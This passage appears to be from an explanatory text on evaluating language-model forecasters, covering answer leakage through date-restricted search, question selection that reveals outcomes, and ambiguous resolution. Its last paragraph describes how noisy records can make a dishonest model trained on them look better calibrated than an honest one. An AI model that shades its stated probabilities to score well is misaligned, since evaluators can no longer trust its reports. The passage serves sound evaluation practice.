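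Search tools can leak answers too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, which hadn't happened yet on the simulated date. Dates on web pages are also unreliable, since publishers can update an article without changing its date. Ye and colleagues therefore also had a language model check the retrieved articles for leaked outcomes.

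The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. If a test given in 2026 includes only resolved questions, "Will the treaty be signed before 2030?" can appear only if the treaty has already been signed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

Ambiguous questions can make a dishonest model look better than an honest one. Suppose the ambiguity leads the people resolving the questions to record 5% of outcomes wrongly, at random. Events with a 98% chance then appear to happen about 93% of the time, so an honest model looks overconfident. A model trained on similar records would learn to say 93% and look calibrated. Two people should resolve each question independently, using criteria written before the outcome, and the developer should calculate scores with and without the disputed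 questions.
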